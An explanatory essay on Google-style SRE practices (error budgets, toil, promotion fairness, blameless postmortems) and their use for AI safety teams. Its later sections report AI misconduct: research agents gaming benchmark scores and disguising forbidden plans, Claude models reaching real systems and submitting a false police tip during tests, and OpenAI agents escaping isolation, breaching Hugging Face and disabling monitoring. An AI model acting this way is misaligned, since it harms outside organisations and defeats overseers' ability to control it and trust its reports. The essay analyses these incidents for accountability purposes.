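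GitLab does make some of this work visible by asking engineers to attach the label "Error Budget Improvement" to tasks that reduce a group's spending, so that reports can track them. An engineer can then point to a labeled task as well as the change in the group's spending, but only if the task repaired something that was already failing. The scores are for groups, and the error budget rules do not connect them to anyone's pay or promotion.

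### How many companies act on their targets

GitLab's rules are milder than Google's example policy, but many companies that have SLOs do less with them. In McCoy and Forsgren's 2020 survey, 55% of those who used SLOs said their only response to a missed target was a non-disciplinary internal action. About 46% rarely reviewed their targets, 9% never did, and only 12% reviewed them after overspending an error budget.

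Those figures are more than six years old. The newer surveys come from companies that sell monitoring software, which have an interest in making SLOs look popular and hard to manage without help. Grafana Labs published *The state of observability in 2025* (2025) and a smaller survey of senior staff in *The observability maturity curve* (2025). The others are Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) and Dynatrace's *The State of SRE and Platform Engineering* (2026).

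| Who paid, and survey dates | Who answered | Use of SLOs |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs, September 2024 to January 2025 | 1,255 people, recruited mainly through its own website, newsletters and events | In production according to 29% of SREs, 18% of developers, 32% of engineering directors and 14% of chief technology officers |
| Grafana Labs, July 2025 | 150 IT decision-makers, all directors or above | 86% have them, and 39% use them to prioritize engineering work |
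| Catchpoint, July and August 2025 | 418 people in reliability work, 68% of them in North America | 24% actively use SLOs or error budgets to detect or reduce slowdowns |
| Dynatrace, October 2025 to January 2026 | 919 leaders and managers at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | 89% use them on at least some teams |

The survey results range from 14% to 89%, largely because the surveys asked different people different questions. Dynatrace counts a large company as having SLOs even if only some of its teams have them. Catchpoint asked only about slowdowns, so its 24% doesn't measure how many companies have SLOs at all. Grafana's larger survey counts only SLOs in production, and including people who were still investigating or testing them raises the figure to 73%. Grafana Labs' *4th annual Observability Survey*, with 1,363 responses collected up to January 2026, put the same broad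 measure at roughly three-quarters. Most large companies probably have SLOs somewhere by now, and perhaps half use them widely.

The most useful comparison on enforcement comes from Grafana's survey of 150 decision-makers, in which fewer than half of the companies with SLOs use them to decide what engineers work on. The main uses are tracking agreements with customers, setting off alerts and reporting to management. Only 3% of respondents described their SLOs as advanced and automated. Grafana Labs (2026) later quoted Richard Lam, one of its product directors, as saying, "The next frontier isn't defining SLOs; it's enforcing them." Lam has a commercial interest, since Grafana sells SLO software, but his remark suggests that most customers don't yet enforce their SLOs.

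Senior managers may not see much of this information. In Catchpoint's survey, 21% said their organization tracked reliability through formal business-level measures, while 38% said only engineering and operations teams tracked it. GitLab does better than most on both counts, because its product managers are responsible for the budget and a group that overspends is supposed to change what it works on. But a company could follow all of GitLab's rules without stopping a launch, so the share of companies that freeze releases is probably well below 39%.

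## Counting toil and checking promotion rates at Google

An error budget counts the failures that reach users but not the hours engineers spend keeping the service running, so a service might be well within its budget only because someone restarts it by hand every night. Google counts those hours separately and limits them. It also compares the promotion rates of SREs and other engineers, which neither count measures.

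### The six marks of toil

In an example from Google's Workbook, an engineer called Anne logs in to a web server when its directory for temporary files is 95% full, and deletes log files that nobody needs. Her task has all six marks of toil:

- It is manual. If Anne used a script, the time she spent running it would still count.
- It is repetitive. Solving a problem for the first or second time isn't toil.
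- A machine could do it, or a better design could make it unnecessary.
- It is tactical, meaning that she is reacting to an alert rather than following a plan.
- It has no lasting value, because the directory will fill up again.
- It grows with the service. Twice as many servers will have roughly twice as many full directories.

A task can be toil without having every characteristic of toil. Work that needs human judgment usually isn't toil, but Google counts it as toil if a better design would make the judgment unnecessary. For example, if a badly designed service sends its SREs several complicated alerts a day, answering them is toil until someone simplifies the service.

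Google classes team meetings, training and HR paperwork as overhead rather than toil, because they aren't directly tied to running a service. Grungy work with lasting value, such as untangling years-old code, isn't toil either. Toil doesn't have to be unpleasant, and Google concedes that predictable, repetitive tasks can be calming in small doses.

### How Google counts it

Much toil arrives as a request to one person, who handles it without anyone else noticing. Harvieux (2020), in *Identifying and tracking toil using SRE principles*, describes a Google SRE team split between Sydney and Mountain View, California. The Sydney engineers were frustrated because their Mountain View colleagues never finished the projects they had promised. A Sydney engineer who visited Mountain View found that local developers were interrupting the engineers there throughout the day, in person and by chat.

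The team then required developers to file every request in the bug tracker. It took three months to change everyone's habits, but then the two offices could share the requests, see how long each one took and find repeated problems worth fixing. Jamie Wilkinson, an SRE on the team, called it "a watershed moment" when everyone saw the rates of incoming and outgoing requests. The counts showed that the Mountain View engineers, who had looked unproductive from Sydney, were overloaded.

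Ticket counts are harder to compare across the whole company because teams have different kinds of toil, so another Google engineer, Vivek Rau, surveyed all SREs every three months. Harvieux's sample questions cover what share of the past four weeks went on toil, where it came from, and whether the engineer had a long-term project. They also cover toil that the engineer could automate but hasn't, because the toil itself takes up the time. The answers are estimates from memory, and engineers who want help have a reason to overestimate their toil.

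Once a team has counted its toil, it can work out whether automation is worth the effort. Suppose a team spends five hours a week handling 50 requests for extra storage, at six minutes each. If an engineer needs 80 hours to build a form that grants the requests automatically, and 20 hours a year to maintain it, the time saved will exceed the time spent after about 17 weeks. She can then cite the hours saved in her case for promotion.

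### What the 50% limit covers

Google's limit is 50% of each SRE's time, averaged over a few quarters or a year because toil comes in bursts. It isn't entirely clear what the limit covers. Google's first SRE book describes it as a limit on "operational work (i.e., toil)", as if the two were the same.

The blog post *On Toil*, apparently by the former Google SRE Murali Suriar, objects that a lot of operational work isn't toil. If a fire closes a data center for six months, engineers have to move services elsewhere and recover data, which is operational work but is neither repetitive nor easy to automate. The Workbook likewise applies the limit to all operational work, whether or not it is toil.

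The difference matters to the engineers. Suppose an SRE with a 40-hour week spends 20 hours on toil and another ten on unusual incidents and planning for growth, which leaves ten for projects. She would just meet a limit on toil alone, but would exceed the same limit on all operational work by ten hours.

*That 50% Thing* (Reilly, 2020) says the rule has loosened over time. When Reilly started her first SRE job in 2006, it meant that every SRE should spend half their time writing code. Later it meant spending at most half their time on operations, which she thinks is fine because setting up a ready-made tool or writing documentation can also improve a service. Then people began to read it as allowing up to half their time on toil. Reilly, who worked at Google for 12 years, thinks SREs should do no more toil than other engineers, and wants stricter limits.

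Being on call uses up much of the 50% limit. In each rotation, a typical SRE at Google spends one week as the main person on call and another as the backup. That takes up two weeks in six, or 33% of her time, in a team of six, and 25% in a team of eight. By the same arithmetic, a team of four would reach the limit from on-call weeks alone.

Google's surveys put average toil at about 33%, but individual answers ranged from 0% to 80%. The engineers at 0% had pure development projects and no on-call duty. Although the average is well within the limit, someone at 80% still has too much toil, so Google wants managers to share the work more evenly and find that person a satisfying project.

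### When a team passes the limit

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that Google holds quarterly service reviews to measure how much operational work each team has. If a team consistently spends less than half its time on development, Google redirects its work or dissolves the team. He wanted someone outside the team to check because engineers can get used to the workload and stop noticing it.

SREs can also hand a service back to its developers, who then have to answer the pager themselves. Treynor Sloss warned developers that if they built a system that was a disaster to run, the SREs would leave for other teams and he would let them. Once too few remained, the developers would have to run it. The threat was credible because SREs were scarce and could transfer freely, and because senior management, up to the chief executive, had always backed them.

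This gives developers a reason to care about work that SREs do. Without the limit, developers could save themselves effort by shipping software that needs constant attention, and SREs who coped with it would be given more of it. But *On Toil* notes that the threat depends on SREs having other teams to join. It works less well in a company with five SREs, or one that doesn't let people transfer. Treynor Sloss doesn't say how often Google dissolved a team or handed back a service.

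### Promotion rates

The SRE book warns that nobody can make a career out of grunge and, more directly, that an engineer's progress will slow or stop if she spends too little time on projects. The limit on operational work protects time for work that a promotion committee will recognize, so it should help SREs get promoted, but it can't show whether the committee treats them fairly.

Treynor Sloss told Murphy that Google tracked promotion rates at each level for SREs from both software and systems backgrounds, and compared them with the rates for software engineers and for engineering as a whole. He said the rates were "statistically identical".

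An error budget would not have produced this result. A team could meet its SLO every quarter while the committee promoted only the developers, and the budget would not show it. The interview lists equal status and error budgets as separate parts of SRE. A company that copies only the error budget therefore lacks SRE's check on whether promotions are fair.

Google also published no figures, which weakens the claim. Suppose there are 150 SREs at one level, and Google promotes 20% of other engineers at that level each year. Even if the SREs had the same chance of promotion, their rate in a given year could easily fall between about 14% and 26%. If their real chance were only 16%, a single year's comparison would probably not reveal the difference.

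Even truly equal promotion rates wouldn't show that Google rewards prevention, because the committee may have promoted SREs for the software they wrote and given them no credit for the outages they prevented. That would still be a good result for SREs as a group, but less good for those best at noticing trouble early.

### Accounts from outside Google's management

Former Google engineers have written about related problems, but their accounts neither confirm nor refute the promotion figures. Reilly writes that teams running live services expected the same status and salary as teams building features, but this doesn't show whether they received them.

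In her talk *Being Glue*, Tanya Reilly describes "glue work", work that makes a team better but isn't anyone's official project, such as improving its processes. Senior engineers get some credit for it as technical leadership. A junior engineer who does too much of it may damage her career or even leave the industry. In *Glue work considered harmful*, Goedecke adds examples like updating documentation and helping new colleagues get started, and says companies pass over people who do glue work in favor of those who deliver features. Glue work often has lasting value, so a limit on toil would do little to protect the people who do it.

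An anonymous Google SRE complained more directly in a 2022 Glassdoor review titled *Impossible to get promo*. The reviewer said that a promotion case required colleagues to approve a series of design documents and code changes, and that those colleagues wouldn't put in the time. This is a single angry review and doesn't compare SREs with developers, but it fits the suspicion that promotion depended on documented projects.

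In *SRE in the Real World*, Suriar and Murphy tell SREs laid off by Google that the company cares about reliability more than most, and measures it. They warn that at other companies "toil is the job", and managers may not directly reward work that makes a service easier to run in the long term. They recommend discussing such work with management before spending much time on it.

Some former Google SREs may therefore need other ways to show what they do. In *Important but Not Urgent*, Nolan recommends that SRE teams write a plan for the next couple of years. Without one, a team might spend years improving how it restarts a system and never spend the year needed to redesign the system. In another essay in the same book, Nolan suggests setting internal SLOs for routine preventive jobs, such as checking backups, and showing on a dashboard whether the team meets them.

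This lets a team measure preventive work even when nothing goes wrong. For example, a team could report that it restored 98% of its backups in tests this quarter. The number doesn't measure how much harm the tests prevented, but it lets a manager see that someone did the work and notice if it stops.

### Which safety work is toil

An AI company could copy Google's comparison by checking whether its safety staff are promoted as often as its other researchers and engineers at the same level. It is unclear whether any AI company does this, or how much credit reviewers give safety staff for preventing harm.

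Selection for a training program differs from promotion, but it shows one way to assess safety researchers. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 applicants to the summer 2026 round of MATS, an AI safety fellowship, took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction and received a score and a label such as "Meets expectations". A test like this assesses judgment directly, without waiting years to see whether a project succeeds.

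Applied to safety work, Google's definition of toil would give roughly these results:

| Task | Category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same tests by hand on each new version of a model | Toil | A machine could do it, and it grows with the number of versions |
| Sorting conversations that a filter has flagged as harmful | Mostly toil | It grows with the number of users, though unclear cases need judgment |
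| Correcting wrong answers in a set of test questions | Grungy work | Every later test is more accurate |
| Investigating a kind of deception that nobody has seen before | Engineering or research | The problem is new |
| Attending a weekly planning meeting | Overhead | It isn't tied to running the model |

The work of sorting flagged conversations can grow quickly. Suppose users hold 50 million conversations a day and a filter flags one in 10,000. At two minutes each, the 5,000 flagged conversations take 167 hours, or the full working day of about 21 people. If the number of users doubled, the team would need twice as many people. A safety team that counted these hours could show that it had no time left for research, as the Mountain View engineers did with their requests.

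But safety staff should be more careful than SREs about automating all their toil. Someone who reads flagged conversations may come across a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to look for. If software sorts all the conversations into existing categories, the company saves staff time but may miss new kinds of misuse. Having staff regularly read a small random sample would take little time and seems worth keeping.

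### Agents that improve safety scores

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, can already do some work well above toil. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with minimal human help. One of these failures is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its fellowship program ran a larger experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten kinds of failure to reduce, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Each failure was measured by three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a scoring rule. Five agents worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained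 a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and propose something better.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result it closed. They combined the scores across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40%, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

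The agents made progress on all ten failures. The share of the gap they closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing what the user wants. The best-scoring methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On the four failures where at least one human idea made progress without harming the model's other abilities, the agents overtook the best human idea after 8.6 hours on average. Running the team of five agents for that long cost roughly $172, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the computers used for training. One researcher working the full eight hours at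 $150 an hour cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans had to submit an idea without testing and improving it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. But the contest's rules don't explain as easily why some agents that started from the human ideas did no better than the ones that chose their own direction.

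A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. In other attempts, agents copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a winning method, but the researchers warn that agents more intent on high scores might try harder to manipulate their scores.

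The main experiments used small models. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and its best method closed 65% of the gap across the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%.

### Judging which research is worth doing

Models did much worse at judging research proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred.

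The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with the benchmark 77% of the time.

Estimated human agreement was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% for the revised scores in which researchers had strong confidence, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues kept only fairly clear pairs, whose scores differed by at least two points. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to give a considered opinion.

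If experienced researchers often disagree about which project is better, a promotion committee would also struggle to reward someone for choosing well, at least until the results come in.

### Whether the easiest work to score goes first

Together, the two studies suggest that AI will take over the safety work that is easiest to score before it takes over the rest. An agent can try a method, see the score and try again, while a poor choice of research direction may take months to show. Another experiment with a clear score fits this pattern. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that they achieved 97% of the possible improvement after 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

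The evidence is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed, so their experiment couldn't have shown agents succeeding at work that has no score. The TASTE test also gave models no chance to run experiments. Bad judgment about proposals matters less when an agent can test 150 methods at half an hour each, and the agents that chose their own directions did as well as those that started from human ideas. Bad judgment would matter much more in a six-month project.

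The boundary may also move. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a great deal of work on improving how people evaluate AI research. If they succeed, more safety work will become easy to score, and agents will be able to do more of it.

For now, the inference seems likely to hold for tasks where experiments take few resources and the scores can be trusted. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, agents to search for promising methods, and people to refine those methods. An SRE who automates her toil also moves on to harder work, and she can show how many hours she saved.

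A safety researcher known for lowering a model's rate of harmful answers is less secure, because an agent may soon do the same work for a few dollars an hour. She could move on to finding failures that have no benchmark yet, or catching agents that cheat, but her success would be harder to measure. If a company promoted safety staff mainly on benchmark scores, it would then be rewarding the work it least needed people to do.

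Google's comparison of promotion rates avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require a score for anyone's work. An AI company could check whether it promotes safety staff less often than other researchers, even if it couldn't measure the harm that safety work prevents. With only 20 or 30 people at each level, though, it would need to combine several years of promotions to tell a real difference from chance.

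## Blameless postmortems at Google and at AI companies

Promotion rates can show whether a company treats its SREs fairly as a group, but a promotion committee also needs evidence about each engineer. At Google, some of that evidence comes from the blameless postmortems engineers write after failures. AI companies now publish similar accounts of what went wrong with their models. In November 2026, California cited some of OpenAI's published findings in a lawsuit against the company, which gives other AI companies a reason to publish less.

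### From hospitals and cockpits to Etsy

Google traces blameless culture to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. American pilots, for instance, can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This helps other pilots learn from errors that might otherwise have stayed secret.

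John Allspaw helped popularize the idea among software engineers with an essay he wrote in 2012, when he was a technology executive at the online marketplace Etsy. He reposted it on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In it, he argues against what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the belief that a company can get rid of errors by getting rid of the people who make them.

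Allspaw thinks blame starts a cycle. Suppose an engineer deletes the wrong files and her manager reprimands her. The next time something goes wrong, she and the colleagues who saw her reprimanded say as little as possible about what they did. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, and engineers hear less about hidden faults, so eventually someone else makes the same mistake.

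At Etsy, an engineer who contributed to an accident could describe what she did, saw and assumed without fear of punishment. Allspaw wanted investigators to find out why her action made sense to her at the time, since she wouldn't have taken it otherwise. Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* reports that some engineers even emailed the whole company about their own mistakes so that nobody would repeat them.

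The argument that punishment encourages silence is convincing, but the evidence that blameless postmortems reduce failures is thinner. Allspaw gives no figures. Google says it is confident that its postmortems have led to fewer outages, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

### How Google writes a postmortem

Google demonstrates the method in its Workbook with a real outage. The company keeps some of its servers in other companies' data centers, and software erases their disks before anyone removes them. One erasure job wiped the disks but failed at a later step, so engineers ran it again. This time the list of machines to erase was empty, and a bug made the software interpret an empty list as meaning every machine. Within minutes it had erased the disks of all these servers worldwide. Users noticed only slightly slower responses, but Google needed two days to reinstall the machines.

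Teams agree in advance on what triggers a postmortem, so nobody has to argue about it after a failure. Common triggers are any loss of data, a long enough outage, a slow recovery, a fault the monitoring missed, and an on-call engineer having to step in. Some teams add an error-budget rule, such as the mobile game's 20% threshold. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a postmortem.

The people involved then write down what happened and when, how they stopped it and how it affected users. When they look for causes, they focus on the system rather than on who ran the job twice. In this case, they would ask why the software accepted an empty list and why nothing limited how many machines one command could erase.

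The repairs they propose are called action items, and Google wants each one to have an owner, a priority, a tracking number and a result that someone can check. One repair from this outage, an alarm for when the service loses more than a set percentage of its machines, has a result that can be checked. The Workbook contrasts the good postmortem with a deliberately bad one of the same outage, which blames engineers by name and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The bad version also took four months to publish, by which time people would have forgotten details, while the good one took less than a week.

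Senior engineers check that the draft's analysis goes deep enough and that the repairs have the right priority. The team then shares the draft as widely as is useful and adds it to an archive.

Three years after the disks were erased, a similar fault took some of these servers out of service again. Google says the repairs from the first postmortem greatly limited the damage. The engineers who made those repairs now had evidence that their work had helped, which people who prevent failures rarely have.

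### Applause for a four-minute outage

A postmortem can make its author known well beyond their team. Google has featured an interesting "postmortem of the month" in a newsletter to the whole organization. Reading clubs discuss others, sometimes years after the incident, and new SREs reenact past incidents as training. The Workbook gives a hypothetical example in which colleagues recommend "Sara" as the expert on a type of failure because she worked out how to fix it.

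Google also recommends more formal rewards, including good performance reviews and promotion for people who spread a postmortem's lessons across the company. It warns that rewarding engineers for writing postmortems but not for finishing the repairs would let unfinished repairs pile up. Twice a year it has held "FixIt" weeks, in which the SREs who close the most action items receive small gifts and appear on a leaderboard. The leaderboard probably favors easy repairs, so a promotion committee should also look at what each repair did.

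The best-known reward came at a company-wide meeting in 2014. An SRE described a release that he had tested thoroughly, but that took down a critical service when it interacted unexpectedly with another system. He undid the release immediately, so the outage lasted only four minutes. According to Google, he received two peer bonuses (small cash awards from colleagues) and loud applause from an audience of thousands that included the company's founders.

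Applauding this was sensible, because the next engineer whose release breaks something will be quicker to undo it and admit it if she expects applause instead of a reprimand. But an SRE who had found the same interaction a day before the release would have had nothing to present at the meeting. Rewards for postmortems mostly go to people who handle failures well, and only indirectly to people who prevent them.

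Writing postmortems for near misses could partly fix this. InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations* defines near misses as incidents that customers didn't notice but someone still had to deal with. According to the article, the VOID, a public database of software incident reports, contains very few of them. Its researchers suspect this is because near misses are hard to spot, don't set off the usual procedures and look bad when a company publicizes them. Under Google's rule that any stakeholder can request a postmortem, a manager could ask for one when an engineer catches a problem in time, and the engineer would then have a document to show.

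Writing the postmortem may soon count for less. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) describes an AI tool that drafts the postmortem and files the action items under human supervision. A committee would then have to judge whether the engineer found the right causes and made the repairs, which it should have been doing already.

### Whether incident statistics can prove an improvement

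An engineer who wants stronger evidence might look at the average length of incidents, which many companies track as *mean time to recovery* (MTTR). If MTTR falls after she introduces a better tool for undoing releases, the tool may not be the cause.

In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), the Google engineer Štěpán Davidovič used a simulation to test whether average incident duration would show a real improvement. He took real incident durations from three companies, which had 103, 173 and 609 incidents in 2019. For each company, he split the incidents at random into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two groups' average durations. He repeated this many times with new random splits. Because he had shortened the incidents himself, he knew the improvement was real.

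The averages often failed to show the improvement. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. She reports that in both versions, the improved group's average was longer about a third of the time. In other runs, the average exaggerated the improvement. Davidovič also found that the average could appear to improve when he had changed nothing.

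Average incident lengths are unreliable because most incidents are short and a few are very long, so one long incident can outweigh dozens of short ones. In one of Nash's examples, a video company's average looked very bad because it had spent 116 hours updating logs, which didn't worry anyone much. Nash found almost no relationship between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were.

In *Measuring Incident Duration*, Benninghoff (2025) thinks giving up on durations altogether would be a mistake. To find out how many incidents it would take to detect an improvement, he simulated incidents with a typical length of 70 minutes, 5% of which lasted more than nine hours. He used a standard statistical test and the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values.

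| True reduction in duration | Incidents before and after the change | How often the test detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 each | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 each | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 each | 96% |
| 25% | 100 each | 38% |
| 50% | 100 each | 97% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years of data to reliably detect a 10% reduction in incident length. It could detect a 50% reduction in two years, but few engineers can halve the length of every incident. An engineer has a better chance of achieving a large reduction for one type of recurring failure. The SRE who cut the time to undo a bad release from 30 minutes to five, an 83% reduction, wouldn't need thousands of cases to show the improvement.

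Average incident duration can also make reliability look worse when an engineer prevents incidents. Suppose a service has eight 15-minute incidents and two four-hour incidents in a year, for an average of one hour. If an engineer prevents all eight short ones, users have two fewer hours of downtime, but the average rises to four hours.

In a 2025 talk, de Vesine and Luck of the monitoring company Datadog warned that MTTR and simple counts of incidents create bad incentives. These measures are still in use. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for the average time to bring an incident under control. In a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at that year's SREcon Americas, two engineers were dismayed that a keynote speaker had brought MTTR back. One of them, Clint Byrum, said Davidovič had "killed it".

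Nash suggests counting other things, such as how many teams an incident involved, how many people read the write-up, and how many near misses there were per incident. These counts help show how a company copes with failures, but they don't measure what any one engineer prevented, so a committee still has to read about the work itself to judge that.

### Anthropic's reports on its own failures

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, followed much of Google's method. Users had complained for weeks that Claude models were giving worse answers, and Anthropic's engineers eventually traced the complaints to three separate faults.

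The first fault began on August 5, when software sent 0.8% of requests for one model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 made this much more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

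The third fault traces back to a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a problem with how Claude chose its next word. They removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but it had also been hiding a different bug. The postmortem explains why the removal seemed reasonable and doesn't name who did it.

Anthropic also explains why finding the faults took so long. Its tests weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from small mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users still got answers, so an indicator that counted only failed requests would probably have missed the problem too. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints. Unlike a good internal postmortem at Google, Anthropic's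 public one lists no owners or deadlines for these repairs, so outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic finished them.

The failures Anthropic reported in 2026 were more serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covered the first of these disclosures, on July 30, nine days after OpenAI announced a similar incident. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

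Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth, from January. Staff found the records of it only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is a good argument for outside investigators, since preparing for one led Anthropic to an incident that its own search had missed.

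Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes one of the changes already in place, a new filter that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less severe behavior that might not have led to a postmortem at a company with a higher threshold. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

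Anthropic left out the names of the organizations and some details of each case, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to judge how minor the cases were. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026).

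### Three investigations of one break-in

OpenAI's incident was the largest of these. In July 2026, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published a longer report on August 26. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in that report that the models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had also compromised parts of its own research systems. The company said it was building more isolated test environments, further restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

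METR investigated separately, and its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Hugging Face did its own investigation and reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The investigators disagreed about the agents' motive. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The fix depends on the motive, because OpenAI could store the answers more securely, but an attempt to work out the scoring would probably reflect what training had taught the agents to pursue and could show up in other tests. METR's account is likely the better one because it had studied the agents' reasoning.

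Investigators of AI incidents also can't assume, as Google does, that everyone involved meant well. They can still extend that useful courtesy to the engineers who set up the test, but they often have to establish whether the model was acting as its developers intended.

### Who should answer for a failure

Allspaw wanted to keep accountability. He argued that engineers who feel safe describing their mistakes become keen to help others avoid them, and that giving an account of the error makes them responsible for part of the repair. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". Google's action items are similar in that each has an owner who has to finish it.

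Blameless postmortems suit honest mistakes, which are probably most of what goes wrong in software. They are less convincing when someone knew better. If an engineer turns off an alarm because it keeps waking him up, his colleagues may reasonably object to a postmortem that blames only the alarm. Allspaw's "just culture" allows for such cases because it requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior, which he wants the people who do the work to help draw.

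A rule against blaming anyone can also protect the wrong people. If a company rushes a test to meet an executive's release date for a model, a postmortem about inadequate isolation may be accurate and still omit the most important cause, the deadline. The engineers would have had little say in that. Executives have a weaker claim to the same protection because they have more control over the systems that postmortems examine.

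People outside the company also object that they never agreed to the arrangement. An Etsy engineer and her manager both benefit if she speaks freely, but Hugging Face's customers get little from a friendly discussion inside OpenAI unless it leads to repairs, and they can't check whether it does. A reasonable compromise is to protect employees who report honestly while holding the company responsible for the harm.

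### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit formally fits that compromise because it names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, not any engineer. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

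Some of the evidence in Bonta's filing came from OpenAI itself, and Boone (2026) describes two examples in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

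But the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for publishing too little. According to Xinhua, it alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI could have avoided that allegation by publishing them all. The same lawyer could therefore conclude that publishing only some incidents is dangerous.

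The timing offers a little evidence about which conclusion OpenAI drew. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, so OpenAI published both findings Boone describes after it knew the state was investigating. The threat of a suit didn't stop it from reporting unflattering results, but it is too early to tell whether the suit itself will.

The financial penalties are unlikely to settle the matter. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting a violation for every misled customer would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to change OpenAI's practices.

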